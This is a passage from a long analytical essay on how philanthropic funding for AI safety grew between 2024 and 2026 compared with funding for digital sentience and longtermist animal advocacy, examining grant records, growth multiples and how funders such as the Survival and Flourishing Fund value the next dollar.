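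Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing several donors' money. This double counting barely affects the multiple. Five funders that pass on or pool other people's money account for about $108 million of the 2026 total. Even if all of that were duplicated, removing it would lower the total by only 6%, and removing the same funders from 2025 as well would leave the multiple at 3.2.

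Missing entries matter more. The Astralis Foundation has no 2025 figure, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so its expected $100 million for 2026 counts entirely as growth. Several new funders also started from zero, which is real growth but is little evidence of how fast established funders are expanding. The eight funders with a positive figure for 2025 expect to give about $1.44 billion in 2026, 2.5 times their 2025 total.

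Two of those eight may fall short. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it has since removed, and in later statements it says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger". Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. If both gave only as much as in 2025, the multiple for the eight funders would be 2.2.

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, includes all of its catastrophic-risk opportunities fund, while the $1 billion for 2026 is for AI. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 raises the multiple for the whole list to 3.6.

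Much of the new money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose wealth also supports Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly doubled its giving in 2026 because he added $29 million to its main round. Jaan Tallinn contributed $34 million, about the same as the fund's whole budget in 2025. Moskovitz is also backing Lightcone Commons. If he gave less, as he might if Meta's shares fell, the boom could end nearly as suddenly as the one in 2022.

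### Money spent, committed and expected

Most of the figures for 2026 are commitments or forecasts, which can be much larger than the amounts paid out. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million for AI safety alone in 2026, which is more than the foundation had paid out across all its programmes by late September. In June the foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

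Commitments can also cover several years. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, and Redwood's $70 million covers two. If Coefficient Giving's typical grant used to last one year and now lasts two, a sixfold rise in commitments would pay for only a threefold rise in yearly budgets. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish the average length of its grants, so it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from longer grants.

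Commitments are probably a better guide than payments to what a gift would achieve now. A group with three years of guaranteed money already knows which of its plans it can afford. Another $10,000 will go to the next plan on its list, even if most of the guaranteed money hasn't arrived.

The largest sums would come later. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give about $37 billion, which is several times what the Gates Foundation spends annually but less than a tenth of all American giving.

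The two companies differ in who controls the money. At Anthropic, whose listing was due in November 2026, the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged shares to match donations by employees. The pledges set how much people will give, but the donors choose the causes. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, which suggests that AI safety will be well funded. But Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the donors are a collection of individuals.

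The OpenAI Foundation's stated priorities are life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. AI resilience includes protection against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money that Manifund counts as AI safety could also count as biosecurity. The priorities don't include animal advocacy or digital sentience.

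Even a small share of this wealth would change the comparison between causes. If 5% of the $37 billion a year went to AI safety, it would match Manifund's total for 2026 and double the field again. Giving 0.1% to digital sentience would provide $37 million a year to a field whose funding Birnbaum put in the low millions. These donors could easily increase the smaller field's budget by a larger factor, which would shift the comparison towards AI safety.

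### Government and company spending

The totals so far exclude what AI developers spend on their own safety teams and most government money, both of which can be large. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed to provide British research on the safety and security of AI agents with computing power that it valued at $250 million, spread over five years.

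Some projects mix government, corporate and philanthropic money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the philanthropic funders on Manifund's list. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so it is unclear how much of the fund to count in the philanthropic total.

Including company and government spending raises the starting total, and so lowers the growth multiple unless that spending has grown as fast as philanthropy. Four funders with usable figures for 2024 (Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund) gave about $245 million that year. They or their successors expect to give $1.27 billion in 2026, about 5.2 times as much, or 4.6 times if Longview only repeats its 2025 giving. If, hypothetically, companies and governments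 spent another $300 million in 2024 and doubled that by 2026, total spending would have grown only 3.4-fold.

Whether a donor should include company spending depends on the project. A company's team that studies the inner workings of AI models may well publish findings that a charity would otherwise have paid for, which leaves donors with fewer opportunities in that area. But it can't replace an independent auditor, whose value comes from not working for the company. The philanthropic multiple is therefore more accurate for audits and advocacy, and the broader one is more accurate for technical research.

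### The range of multiples

Cumulative spending, which may be the better measure for lasting research, has grown more slowly. Trace's $3.5 billion total covers AI safety grants since 2007. If it included all of Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026, about $1.1 billion would remain for the years before 2025, and cumulative spending would have slightly more than tripled in two years. Trace can't include all the 2026 money yet, so the pre-2025 total is probably larger and the growth smaller.

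| Money counted | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 to 2026 | About 6 |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 2024 to September 2026 | Over 5 |
| Four AI safety funders | 2024 to 2026 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund in 2022, Coefficient Giving in 2026, both causes | 2022 to 2026 | About 4 |
| Manifund's full list, AI safety | 2025 to 2026 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
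| Funders on the list with 2025 giving | 2025 to 2026 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| All AI safety grants, cumulative | End of 2024 to end of 2026 | About 3 or less |

The row for 2022 uses the rough $195 million for Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund's $97 million of longtermist awards.

The records suggest that yearly philanthropic giving is roughly 4 to 6 times what it was before the second boom, and 2 to 4 times what it was in 2025. At the lowest multiple in the table, 2.2, the next dollar would keep 45% of its earlier value if η = 1, or 67% if η = 0.5. At the highest, 6, it would keep 17% if η = 1, or 41% if η = 0.5.

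## Grant records for digital sentience and longtermist animal advocacy

Premise 3 is true if moral circle funding has grown by a smaller factor than AI safety funding, which has grown by a factor of 4 to 6. But few funders of moral circle work publish their grants, and some budgets are so small that one grant can noticeably change the growth factor.

### Good Ventures' exit and partial return

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several sub-causes and, by default, would not add new causes in the near term. It said the sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking but didn't name them. A reader commenting on *An update from Good Ventures*, which shared the announcement with the effective altruism community, listed digital minds, wild animals, invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and gene editing.

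Good Ventures made this decision, not the Open Philanthropy staff who recommended its grants. Dustin Moskovitz said in the same discussion that money wasn't the main constraint, because every area also took up his energy, attention and political influence. He worried that digital minds work would make people think fears of an AI catastrophe depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. But he included digital minds in the circle of moral concern, understood that the field needed little money, and hoped another funder would take it on.

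He was less sure about insects. He had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't convinced.

Most of Good Ventures' stated reasons for exiting concerned attention and reputation, so the exit is weak evidence that digital sentience grants were poor value. It is somewhat stronger evidence that insect grants were. Even so, Good Ventures conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. One commenter also doubted the reputational argument, because most of the past year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding.

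The damage to digital sentience groups is hard to measure. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone at Rethink Priorities speculatively estimates that the organisation lost significant funding for digital sentience because of the change. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments.

By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which of its programmes would handle the grants or whether to invite applications. It also played down the change, because it could increasingly direct other donors' money to digital minds work. The October update didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates, so Good Ventures seems to have returned only to the digital minds side of moral circle work.

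Coefficient Giving's published AI totals don't include a separate figure for digital minds. But 1% of the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would be $10 million, probably more than the whole digital sentience field received in 2025. A donor who counts expected funding should already have raised their forecast for the field, before seeing any grants.

### Longview's two funding rounds

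Longview's partners in the 2025 Digital Sentience Consortium were the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes the consortium's call for applications, which closed in July 2025, as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

Longview ran another round in 2026, which closed on 24 July. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers three kinds of support:

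- Grants for organisations and projects, typically between $50,000 and $2 million
- Research fellowships of one to two years, at $55,000 to $150,000 a year
- Stipends for people who want to spend up to a year moving into the field

Neither call gives a total budget or any figures for applicants or awards. Granted AI, a site that lists grant opportunities, reproduces a Longview notice about roughly $2.5 million of vetted projects from the 2025 round that still lacked funding. That figure sets no upper or lower limit on what the consortium did fund.

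The terms of the 2026 call allow very different totals. Ten grants of $100,000 and ten one-year fellowships at $80,000 would cost $1.8 million. Ten grants averaging $400,000 and 20 fellowships at $100,000 would cost $6 million. Birnbaum put the field's funding in the low millions in January 2026, so the larger round could more than double it.

Some digital sentience funding may already be counted in the AI safety totals. According to Manifund, Longview has a private fund for digital minds, which it listed on its AI page, and Manifund's profile of Macroscopic includes AI welfare in AI safety. Moving $5 million from AI safety to digital sentience would reduce Manifund's $1.85 billion AI safety total for 2026 by about 0.3%, but could double the digital sentience total.

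### How much Macroscopic gives to AI welfare

Macroscopic's planned increase from about $30 million to as much as $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the funder's aims as preventing conflict and the catastrophic misuse of AI, and improving AI welfare. Past recipients include both New York University's programme on mind, ethics and policy, which studies the moral status of animals and AI systems, and the Institute for Law and AI.

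The rise may also be smaller than it looks. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes the $100 million as covering investments as well as grants, and Macroscopic has bought shares in AI companies before, including in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. But Macroscopic's grants page, as Manifund quotes it, describes the whole sum as giving.

None of these sources states the share for AI welfare. If it was 5% in both years, AI welfare funding would rise from $1.5 million to $5 million, and if it was 20%, from $6 million to $20 million. The growth would be 3.3-fold only if the share stayed the same. Manifund found that AI governance was the only AI programme named on Macroscopic's staff page, so most of the extra money could go there and leave AI welfare with little growth.

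### New organisations and company programmes

The launch of new groups suggests that funding is rising, but gives little evidence of how fast. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) reports the launch early in the year of Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies what digital minds would mean for society. Eleos AI, an AI welfare research group, hired a chief scientist, and three existing training programmes were running fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. The newsletter doesn't give budgets for any of these, and a university initiative can start with very little money.

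AI companies now pay for some of the work. Anthropic hired an AI welfare researcher, had Eleos assess one of its models, and gave models a way to end distressing conversations. Its published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 included interviews with the model about its situation. According to Longview's call, Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on these questions.

Company spending could easily exceed philanthropic spending. Three welfare researchers would cost about as much as Birnbaum's estimate for the entire field if they each earned the $1 million a year that MacAskill cited for some new AI safety researchers. The companies haven't published what they spend, so the multiples below cover philanthropy only.

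### Whether to count research on consciousness in general

Counting one project could greatly change these totals. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on a neuroscience programme, led by Doris Tsao, that will study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Spread evenly, that is at least $60 million a year. If the field received $2 million in 2024 and $8 million in 2026, adding $60 million to the 2026 figure would turn fourfold growth into 34-fold growth. Counting only 5% of the programme would add $3 million a year, more than the field's assumed budget for 2024.

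There is a reasonable case for counting some grants for consciousness research as digital sentience funding, because researchers already use theories of consciousness to assess AI systems. For example, Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model scores language models on more than 200 indicators taken from 13 theories. If neuroscientists ruled out half of those theories, the scores would change.

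But the argument from funding growth is about opportunities that earlier money has used up. A neuroscience laboratory doesn't use up the chance to write a welfare policy for an AI company or to train lawyers in the legal status of AI systems, and it may make such work more valuable by providing better evidence. So the Astera money should count only to the extent that it pays for projects a digital sentience donor would otherwise have funded, which is probably a small part of it.

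### Three ways to count animal advocacy

Animal advocacy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because most groups that help animals don't say whether they are trying to influence the far future. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to animal groups, shows how much the definition of longtermist animal advocacy matters. *Animal Welfare Fund* (Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists the 11 grants it paid in the second half of 2025.

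| Grants counted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | $944,428 | 100% |
| The two focused on invertebrates and other neglected animals | $351,678 | 37% |
| The one focused on AI | $60,000 | 6% |
| Those whose listed purpose mentions the far future | $0 | 0% |

The larger of the two grants for neglected animals pays for a programme leader and a flexible fund at Rethink Priorities, for work on insects, shrimp and wild animals. The other went to Crustacean Compassion, a British group that wants to ban practices such as boiling crabs and lobsters alive. The grant record would look the same whether a donor supported that campaign for the sake of the hundreds of millions of crustaceans caught in the UK each year or for the longtermist reason that a law protecting crabs could later make it easier to protect minds less like ours.

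The $60,000 grant was for AI tools that help animal advocates work faster. It counts as an AI and animals grant, but the tools could mostly affect present-day campaigns.

### Farmed animals as a whole

The broadest definition includes all work on farmed animals. Good Ventures did not cut its farm animal budget when it stopped funding work on invertebrates, and any money this freed was to go to other farm animal work. Funding from other sources has grown unevenly. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports that the fund paid out $1.9 million in February 2026, only $60,000 (about 3%) more than a year earlier.

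One fast-growing fund doesn't change a field's total spending much. In a hypothetical field that spends $200 million a year, an extra $15 million from the EA Animal Welfare Fund would add 7.5%. The field's actual growth may be higher, since the fund writes in *The animal welfare movement could scale fast* that the movement has already had an influx of money and should prepare for more.

On this definition, animal funding has probably grown much less than AI safety funding. But the definition is wrong for the argument, because most of the money it counts pays for work such as cage-free egg campaigns, which donors can support without any view about the far future.

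### Wild animals and invertebrates

The total is smaller if it includes only funding for the beings that longtermist advocates worry people will overlook, and Good Ventures' exit directly affected that funding. Open Philanthropy was paying about half the budget of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* describes what happened after the exit.

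Open Philanthropy's grant of $2 million a year to Wild Animal Initiative was due to end in June 2026. The Navigation Fund made a non-binding commitment to replace it for the remaining six months of the year, at a cost of about $1 million. It made the same commitment to the other animal groups that had regularly received the lost funding, including a New York University programme that gets about $200,000 a year. Wild Animal Initiative was spending about $4 million a year, so the new grant would fund it for three more months, or five if it cut its budget by 40%, to $2.4 million.

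Wild Animal Initiative thought the cut was more likely. It expected most of the savings would come from reducing its grants to academic researchers by 50% to 80%. In August 2026, *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) reported that Wild Animal Initiative had received 400 expressions of interest and chosen 13 research projects to share $727,658.

The Navigation Fund was to decide in late 2026 whether to continue its support. Its plans can change quickly. Manifund notes that the fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which doesn't seem to have materialised. Replacing an old grant keeps a group running but doesn't add to the field's total funding. Spending on wild animals has probably been flat or falling since 2024, while spending on AI safety has risen several-fold.

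### The EA Animal Welfare Fund's growth

Sarek and colleagues report that the EA Animal Welfare Fund raised $10 million in 2025, more than twice what it raised in 2024 and more than in the previous two years combined. Its grantmaking grew more slowly, partly because of a two-month pause in the summer. It recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million in about a year.

*Why now might be the best time ever*, a charity incubator's appeal for people to start animal charities, reported in May 2026 that the fund had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. Those six years include most of 2025, so the fund probably received more than $10 million in those six months.

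The EA Animal Welfare Fund aims to put at least $20 million into its chosen projects (*AWF's plan to deploy $20M to scale impact for billions*, 2025). If it gives that much in 2026, its grants will be about 3.7 times the previous year's. If it also raises $20 million, its income will be more than four times what it was in 2024. Either increase would be similar to the growth in AI safety funding over the same period.

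Part of the fund's new money reportedly came from donors who own shares in AI companies or in businesses that do well when AI does. The wealth behind the AI safety boom is therefore increasing animal funding too, so a donor can't assume that animal funding will stay flat while AI safety funding grows. It is less certain how much of the money supports longtermist work, because the fund's strategy includes cage-free campaigns for hens as well as work on wild animals and farmed shrimp.

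### Money for AI and animals

The narrowest definition covers only work on how AI will affect animals. *Request for proposals for AI x animals* describes a pooled fund that opened in 2026 with support from The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and Stray Dog Institute. Its managers thought they could spend about $500,000 well. They prioritized tools and training for advocates, coordination among groups, and practical research.

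The Falcon Fund, which Manifund launched in April 2026, is closer to moral circle work. It aims to fund tests of whether AI models encourage harm to animals, and passages about animal welfare that AI companies could add to the documents describing how their models should behave. Its fundraising target was $2 million by mid-May. By late September it had given $140,000 in five grants and was offering another $500,000.

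A larger sum may come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which added an animal welfare round in 2026 with an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million. When it sought evaluators for the applications, the fund listed AI for animals and persuading AI systems to value animals among the subjects. Applications closed in June. Recommendations were due in November, and the fund had not published them at the start of that month.

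The final amount could be well outside the estimate. The fund's main round recommended $63 million, compared with an upper estimate of $28 million. If the animal round exceeded its estimate by the same proportion, it would give about $9 million. However, most of the excess in the main round came from Moskovitz's contribution, and the animal round may not receive a similar one.

All this money would go to a field that had very little before. If the field received a hypothetical $200,000 in 2024, the $500,000 pooled fund and the Falcon Fund's $140,000 would together be about three times that amount, and adding $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would make the total about 23 times as large. The real multiple could be almost anything. When a field starts near zero, its growth rate is weak evidence of whether it still has good projects to fund.

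### Growth multiples and premise 3

For digital sentience, a rough estimate can start from $2 million in 2024. That is a guess based on Birnbaum's "low millions", which described the field after Longview's first round. The 2026 figure then depends on what the funders did:

- **Low:** Longview awards $1.8 million and the rest of the field stays at $2 million. Spending roughly doubles.
- **Middle:** Longview awards $6 million and the rest stays the same. Spending grows fourfold.
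- **High:** Another $10 million arrives on top of the middle case, either as a tenth of Macroscopic's planned total or as 1% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money. Spending grows ninefold.

The table compares these multiples, and those for animal work, with AI safety's growth of 4 to 6 times. A shift above 1 favours moral circle work.

| Money counted | Growth, 2024 to 2026 | Shift at η = 1 | Shift at η = 0.5 | Premise 3 |
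|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal work, if it shrank as much as Wild Animal Initiative expected to | 0.6× | 7 to 10 | 2.6 to 3.2 | True |
| All farmed-animal work, in the $200 million example | 1.1× | 3.6 to 5.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 | True |
| Digital sentience, low | 2× | 2 to 3 | 1.4 to 1.7 | True |
| Digital sentience, middle | 4× | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.2 | Borderline |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund, if it raises $20 million | Over 4× | Below 1.5 | Below 1.2 | Borderline |
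| Digital sentience, high | 9× | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | False |

The result for digital sentience also depends on the 2024 baseline. In the middle case, where Longview contributes $6 million, premise 3 is true if the baseline is $3 million, which gives threefold growth, but false if it is $1 million, which gives sevenfold growth. An earlier starting point would be no more reliable, because several of the field's main organisations are only a few years old and spending in 2022 may have been close to zero.

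Funding for digital sentience and AI safety has grown about equally when measured by cumulative spending. If donors had spent $6 million on digital sentience by the end of 2024, then added $4 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, the total would have tripled. The total for AI safety has grown about threefold or slightly less.

Pooling the two kinds of moral circle work would hide most of this. If funding for digital sentience grew from $2 million to $8 million while funding for wild animal work stayed at $4 million, the combined total would only double, and premise 3 would appear to hold. But it would hold mainly because funding for wild animal work had not grown, so it would not support a decision to fund digital sentience.

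Premise 3 is therefore best supported for wild animals and invertebrates, which Good Ventures stopped funding and apparently has not resumed funding. For digital sentience, one more grant of $2 million, the top of Longview's typical range, would raise growth in the middle case from fourfold to fivefold. If AI safety funding has also grown fivefold, that grant would remove the shift.

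## What funders and donors say the next dollar is worth

Nobody has measured how close the two causes were before the boom, so premise 4 rests on judgement. Most funders judge grants one at a time and never publish a figure for the value of their last dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by requiring its evaluators to estimate how the value of a grant falls as it gets bigger.

### How the S-process divides money

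The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works in four steps:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing what the next dollar would achieve at every size of grant. In 2021 evaluators did this by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between those two points bends.
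2. The evaluators vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
3. Software takes turns on the evaluators' behalf. At each turn it gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value per dollar on that evaluator's curves. On a graph of total value against dollars, this is the steepest remaining point.
4. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value letting each one direct more money. They can also change the final amounts.

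In an invented example, one evaluator considers two applicants. For an AI safety lab, the first $1,000 is worth 10 units of good, and the value of each additional $1,000 falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. For a digital sentience group, the first $1,000 is worth 6 units, and the value reaches zero at $300,000. The lab gets the first $400,000, because until then its next $1,000 is worth more than 6 units. After that, the software divides the money so that the next $1,000 is worth the same at either group.

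| Budget | AI safety lab | Digital sentience group | Value of the next $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $550,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 5 |
| $850,000 | $700,000 | $150,000 | 3 |
| $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 | 2 |

A donor choosing between causes needs the information in the last column, but the fund's announcements list the grants without the curves. Even the curves would be hard to compare across evaluators, because each evaluator spends a separate budget and only has to keep the units consistent within their own curves, so one evaluator's 5 may be another's 2.

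The curves also depend on how much an applicant seems able to spend. If the evaluator decides that the digital sentience group could use $600,000 instead of $300,000, the group's share of the $550,000 budget rises from $50,000 to $75,000, even though the evaluator values its first dollar no more than before. Partly for this reason, an evaluator from a 2021 round advised applicants to ask for a lot of money.

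*SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of the 2026 evaluators, illustrates how rough the estimates are. A colleague's curves initially assigned no value to giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. After the author objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on 50. That allows at most 36 minutes for each of the 50. The author spent more than 30 hours but still read no application in full.

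According to the essay, evaluators also pay too little attention to whether Good Ventures would have funded a project anyway. If it would have, the next dollar is worth whatever Good Ventures achieves with the money it saves, and nobody's curve includes that value.

A group can do well in the S-process even if most evaluators see little value in funding it, because one enthusiastic evaluator with a budget is enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $83,000 for Compassion in Machine Learning, which works on how AI models treat animals and other non-humans. All of it came from the three evaluators on one specialised panel. The six evaluators on the main panel and a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves recommended nothing for the group.

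### Why the 2026 round went over its estimate

The fund recommended $63.13 million in its 2026 main round, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Manifund reports how much came from each of the round's three panels, called tracks, and from the simulated average evaluator. The Freedom Track looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered, but evaluators on any track can fund any applicant.

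| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six evaluators | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Simulated average evaluator | None given | $10.40 million |

The total grew mainly because Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder, so the overshoot doesn't necessarily mean that evaluators found far more good projects than the fund expected.

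The Survival and Flourishing Fund also tends to underestimate how much it will give. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's 2025 results cover eleven earlier main rounds, none of which gave less than estimated and most of which gave more. The 2024 round gave twice the midpoint of its estimated range, the 2025 round 2.3 times and the 2026 round 3 times.

The 2026 result shows that the funders preferred giving this $63 million away to keeping it, so the applicants had room for at least that much more funding at the funders' own funding bar. But outsiders don't know where that bar was or whether it had fallen since 2025.

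The number of proposals rose from about 120 to about 200, so the money per proposal rose by only about 10%, from $286,000 to $316,000. If the new proposals were as good as the old ones, the value of the next dollar may have fallen very little. If news of the extra money attracted weaker projects, that value fell further. The average grant grew by about 40%, from $390,000 to $549,000, which would lower the marginal value of money within each group.

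In 2021 evaluators could assign money to a dummy applicant called "hold", which returned it to the funders for later rounds. One evaluator in that year's second round wrote that any evaluator deciding alone how to spend the full $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part because there weren't enough worthwhile uses for it. The fund's two rounds that year gave $19.4 million, less than a third of the 2026 figure. Either many more good projects have appeared or the evaluators have lowered their standards.

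*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) comes closest to showing publicly how the Survival and Flourishing Fund would spend additional money. The fund reran its software with an extra $5 million, and then with an extra $15 million, to see who would get the money. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 and then another $990,000. The rest would have gone in fairly small amounts to more than 50 other recipients and projects.

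This looks like a gradual decline, with no point where good projects suddenly run out. But evaluators had little reason to be careful about the parts of their curves that their budgets would never reach. The 2026 round has also exceeded the simulation's range, which ended at $49 million, the 2025 total plus an extra $15 million. Compassion in Machine Learning isn't on the list, though the fund left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what a group requested.

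Some very small AI safety projects still seem to be short of money. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new programme hosted by Manifund, distributed $1 million. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33, at an average of about $30,000. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects, the programme left another 58 unfunded, and funding them at the same average would have cost only about $1.8 million. A donor would need to know how high the reviewers' standard for endorsement was, but some decent projects clearly still lack a funder.

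### Coefficient Giving's estimate for outside donors

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that outside donors can find AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gives four reasons but no calculation.

Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Some conservative policy groups, for example, may not suit Good Ventures however good their work is. Who the donor is also matters to policy groups, so a group working on European policy can do more with a dollar from a recognisably European funder.

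Many groups want Good Ventures to supply less than half their budget. An outside dollar can then allow them to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This sounds like a doubling of the gift, but the second dollar would otherwise have paid for something else. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth 1 and a dollar to the group is worth v, the outside gift achieves:

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the group is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. If v is 1.5, the gift is worth 2, and if v is 3, it is worth 5. A match can raise a modest advantage into Coefficient Giving's range, but only for groups already better than Good Ventures' marginal grant.

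The third reason is that a field with one dominant funder suffers from that funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of that work. This is a good argument for having several funders, but it helps a particular donor only if that donor can spot what Coefficient Giving has missed.

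The last reason is that AI safety is underfunded in general. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. But underfunding would raise the value of Good Ventures' own dollars too, so it can't explain why an outside donor's dollars would be worth more.

Coefficient Giving has an interest in the answer because it already advises more than 20 donors on AI safety and is looking for others who will give at least $250,000 a year. But it also probably knows more about rejected AI safety grants than anyone else, and admitting that its main funder passes up better opportunities doesn't obviously make it look good. A reasonable discount for its interest might bring the range down to 1.5 to 3, but any such adjustment is a guess.

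Even the discounted range matters for the choice between causes. In the middle case for digital sentience, the boom in AI safety funding shifted the comparison toward digital sentience by a factor of 1 to 1.5 at η = 1. A donor could gain more than that by choosing a better AI safety grant. But a fair comparison would also look for the best unfunded project in digital sentience instead of the average one.

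The estimate also dates from October 2025, before most of the growth in funding. Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant may now be weaker, which would raise the multiple. But other funders have also grown and may have funded many of the best opportunities Good Ventures left, which would lower it.

### Money today and money in two years

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving argued that money an organisation receives now is worth more than money it receives in two years. One reason is that organisations take time to expand, a point Kaufman also made about early donations. Coefficient Giving also thinks AI able to transform society could arrive within a few years, which would leave less time for later money to help.

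Coefficient Giving does not estimate how much more money is worth today than later. Its argument is also a stronger case for giving early than for giving to AI safety. A field with a few dozen workers probably needs more time to prepare for new money than one with thousands, so someone who expects a wave of donations to reach digital sentience in 2028 has at least as much reason to fund it early. The point about short timelines, however, mostly favours whichever work has to succeed before powerful AI arrives.

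Coefficient Giving still rejects many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project fell below its funding bar. Small donors might find cost-effective projects among those it rejected, if they could tell which ones Coefficient Giving judged poor and which it had no time to pursue.

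Some of the new money pays for more expensive inputs. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to buy more computing power and offer higher salaries to attract top people. If a safety group has to pay each researcher 50% more, a dollar buys a third less of a researcher's time, so returns fall even if the research is just as good. Epoch AI, however, is roughly tripling its capacity, and its new grant provides at least 2.7 times as much money per year as Coefficient Giving's previous four years of support.

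Funders that have just expanded have a motive to describe opportunities as plentiful, but committing over $1 billion is stronger evidence of what they believe than a blog post is. Coefficient Giving must think its marginal AI safety grant is at least about as good as saving the money, though it hasn't published a comparison with a marginal grant for digital minds.

### Groups outside Good Ventures' reach

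In January 2025 an evaluator from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that groups without access to Good Ventures' money faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. The groups without access included Republican-leaning think tanks, organisations linked to the rationalist community (an online movement concerned with better reasoning), many policy groups outside the United States, and digital sentience groups. This is therefore one of the few estimates that cover both AI safety and moral circle work.

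The evaluator guessed that such groups could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. If this left them with a quarter of the funding they would otherwise have had, a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher would imply an η of 0.3 to 0.8, close to the estimates from medical research. Both inputs are one person's guesses, so the agreement doesn't prove much. At least one donor found the argument persuasive enough to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned, so that they could give quickly.

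The same evaluator expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and that seems to be happening. Good Ventures became open to digital minds grants again in late 2025. That year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks Good Ventures had reportedly stopped funding. The fund had nearly twice as much to distribute in 2026 as in 2025. The 1.5 to 3 range is probably too high now, but nobody has published an update.

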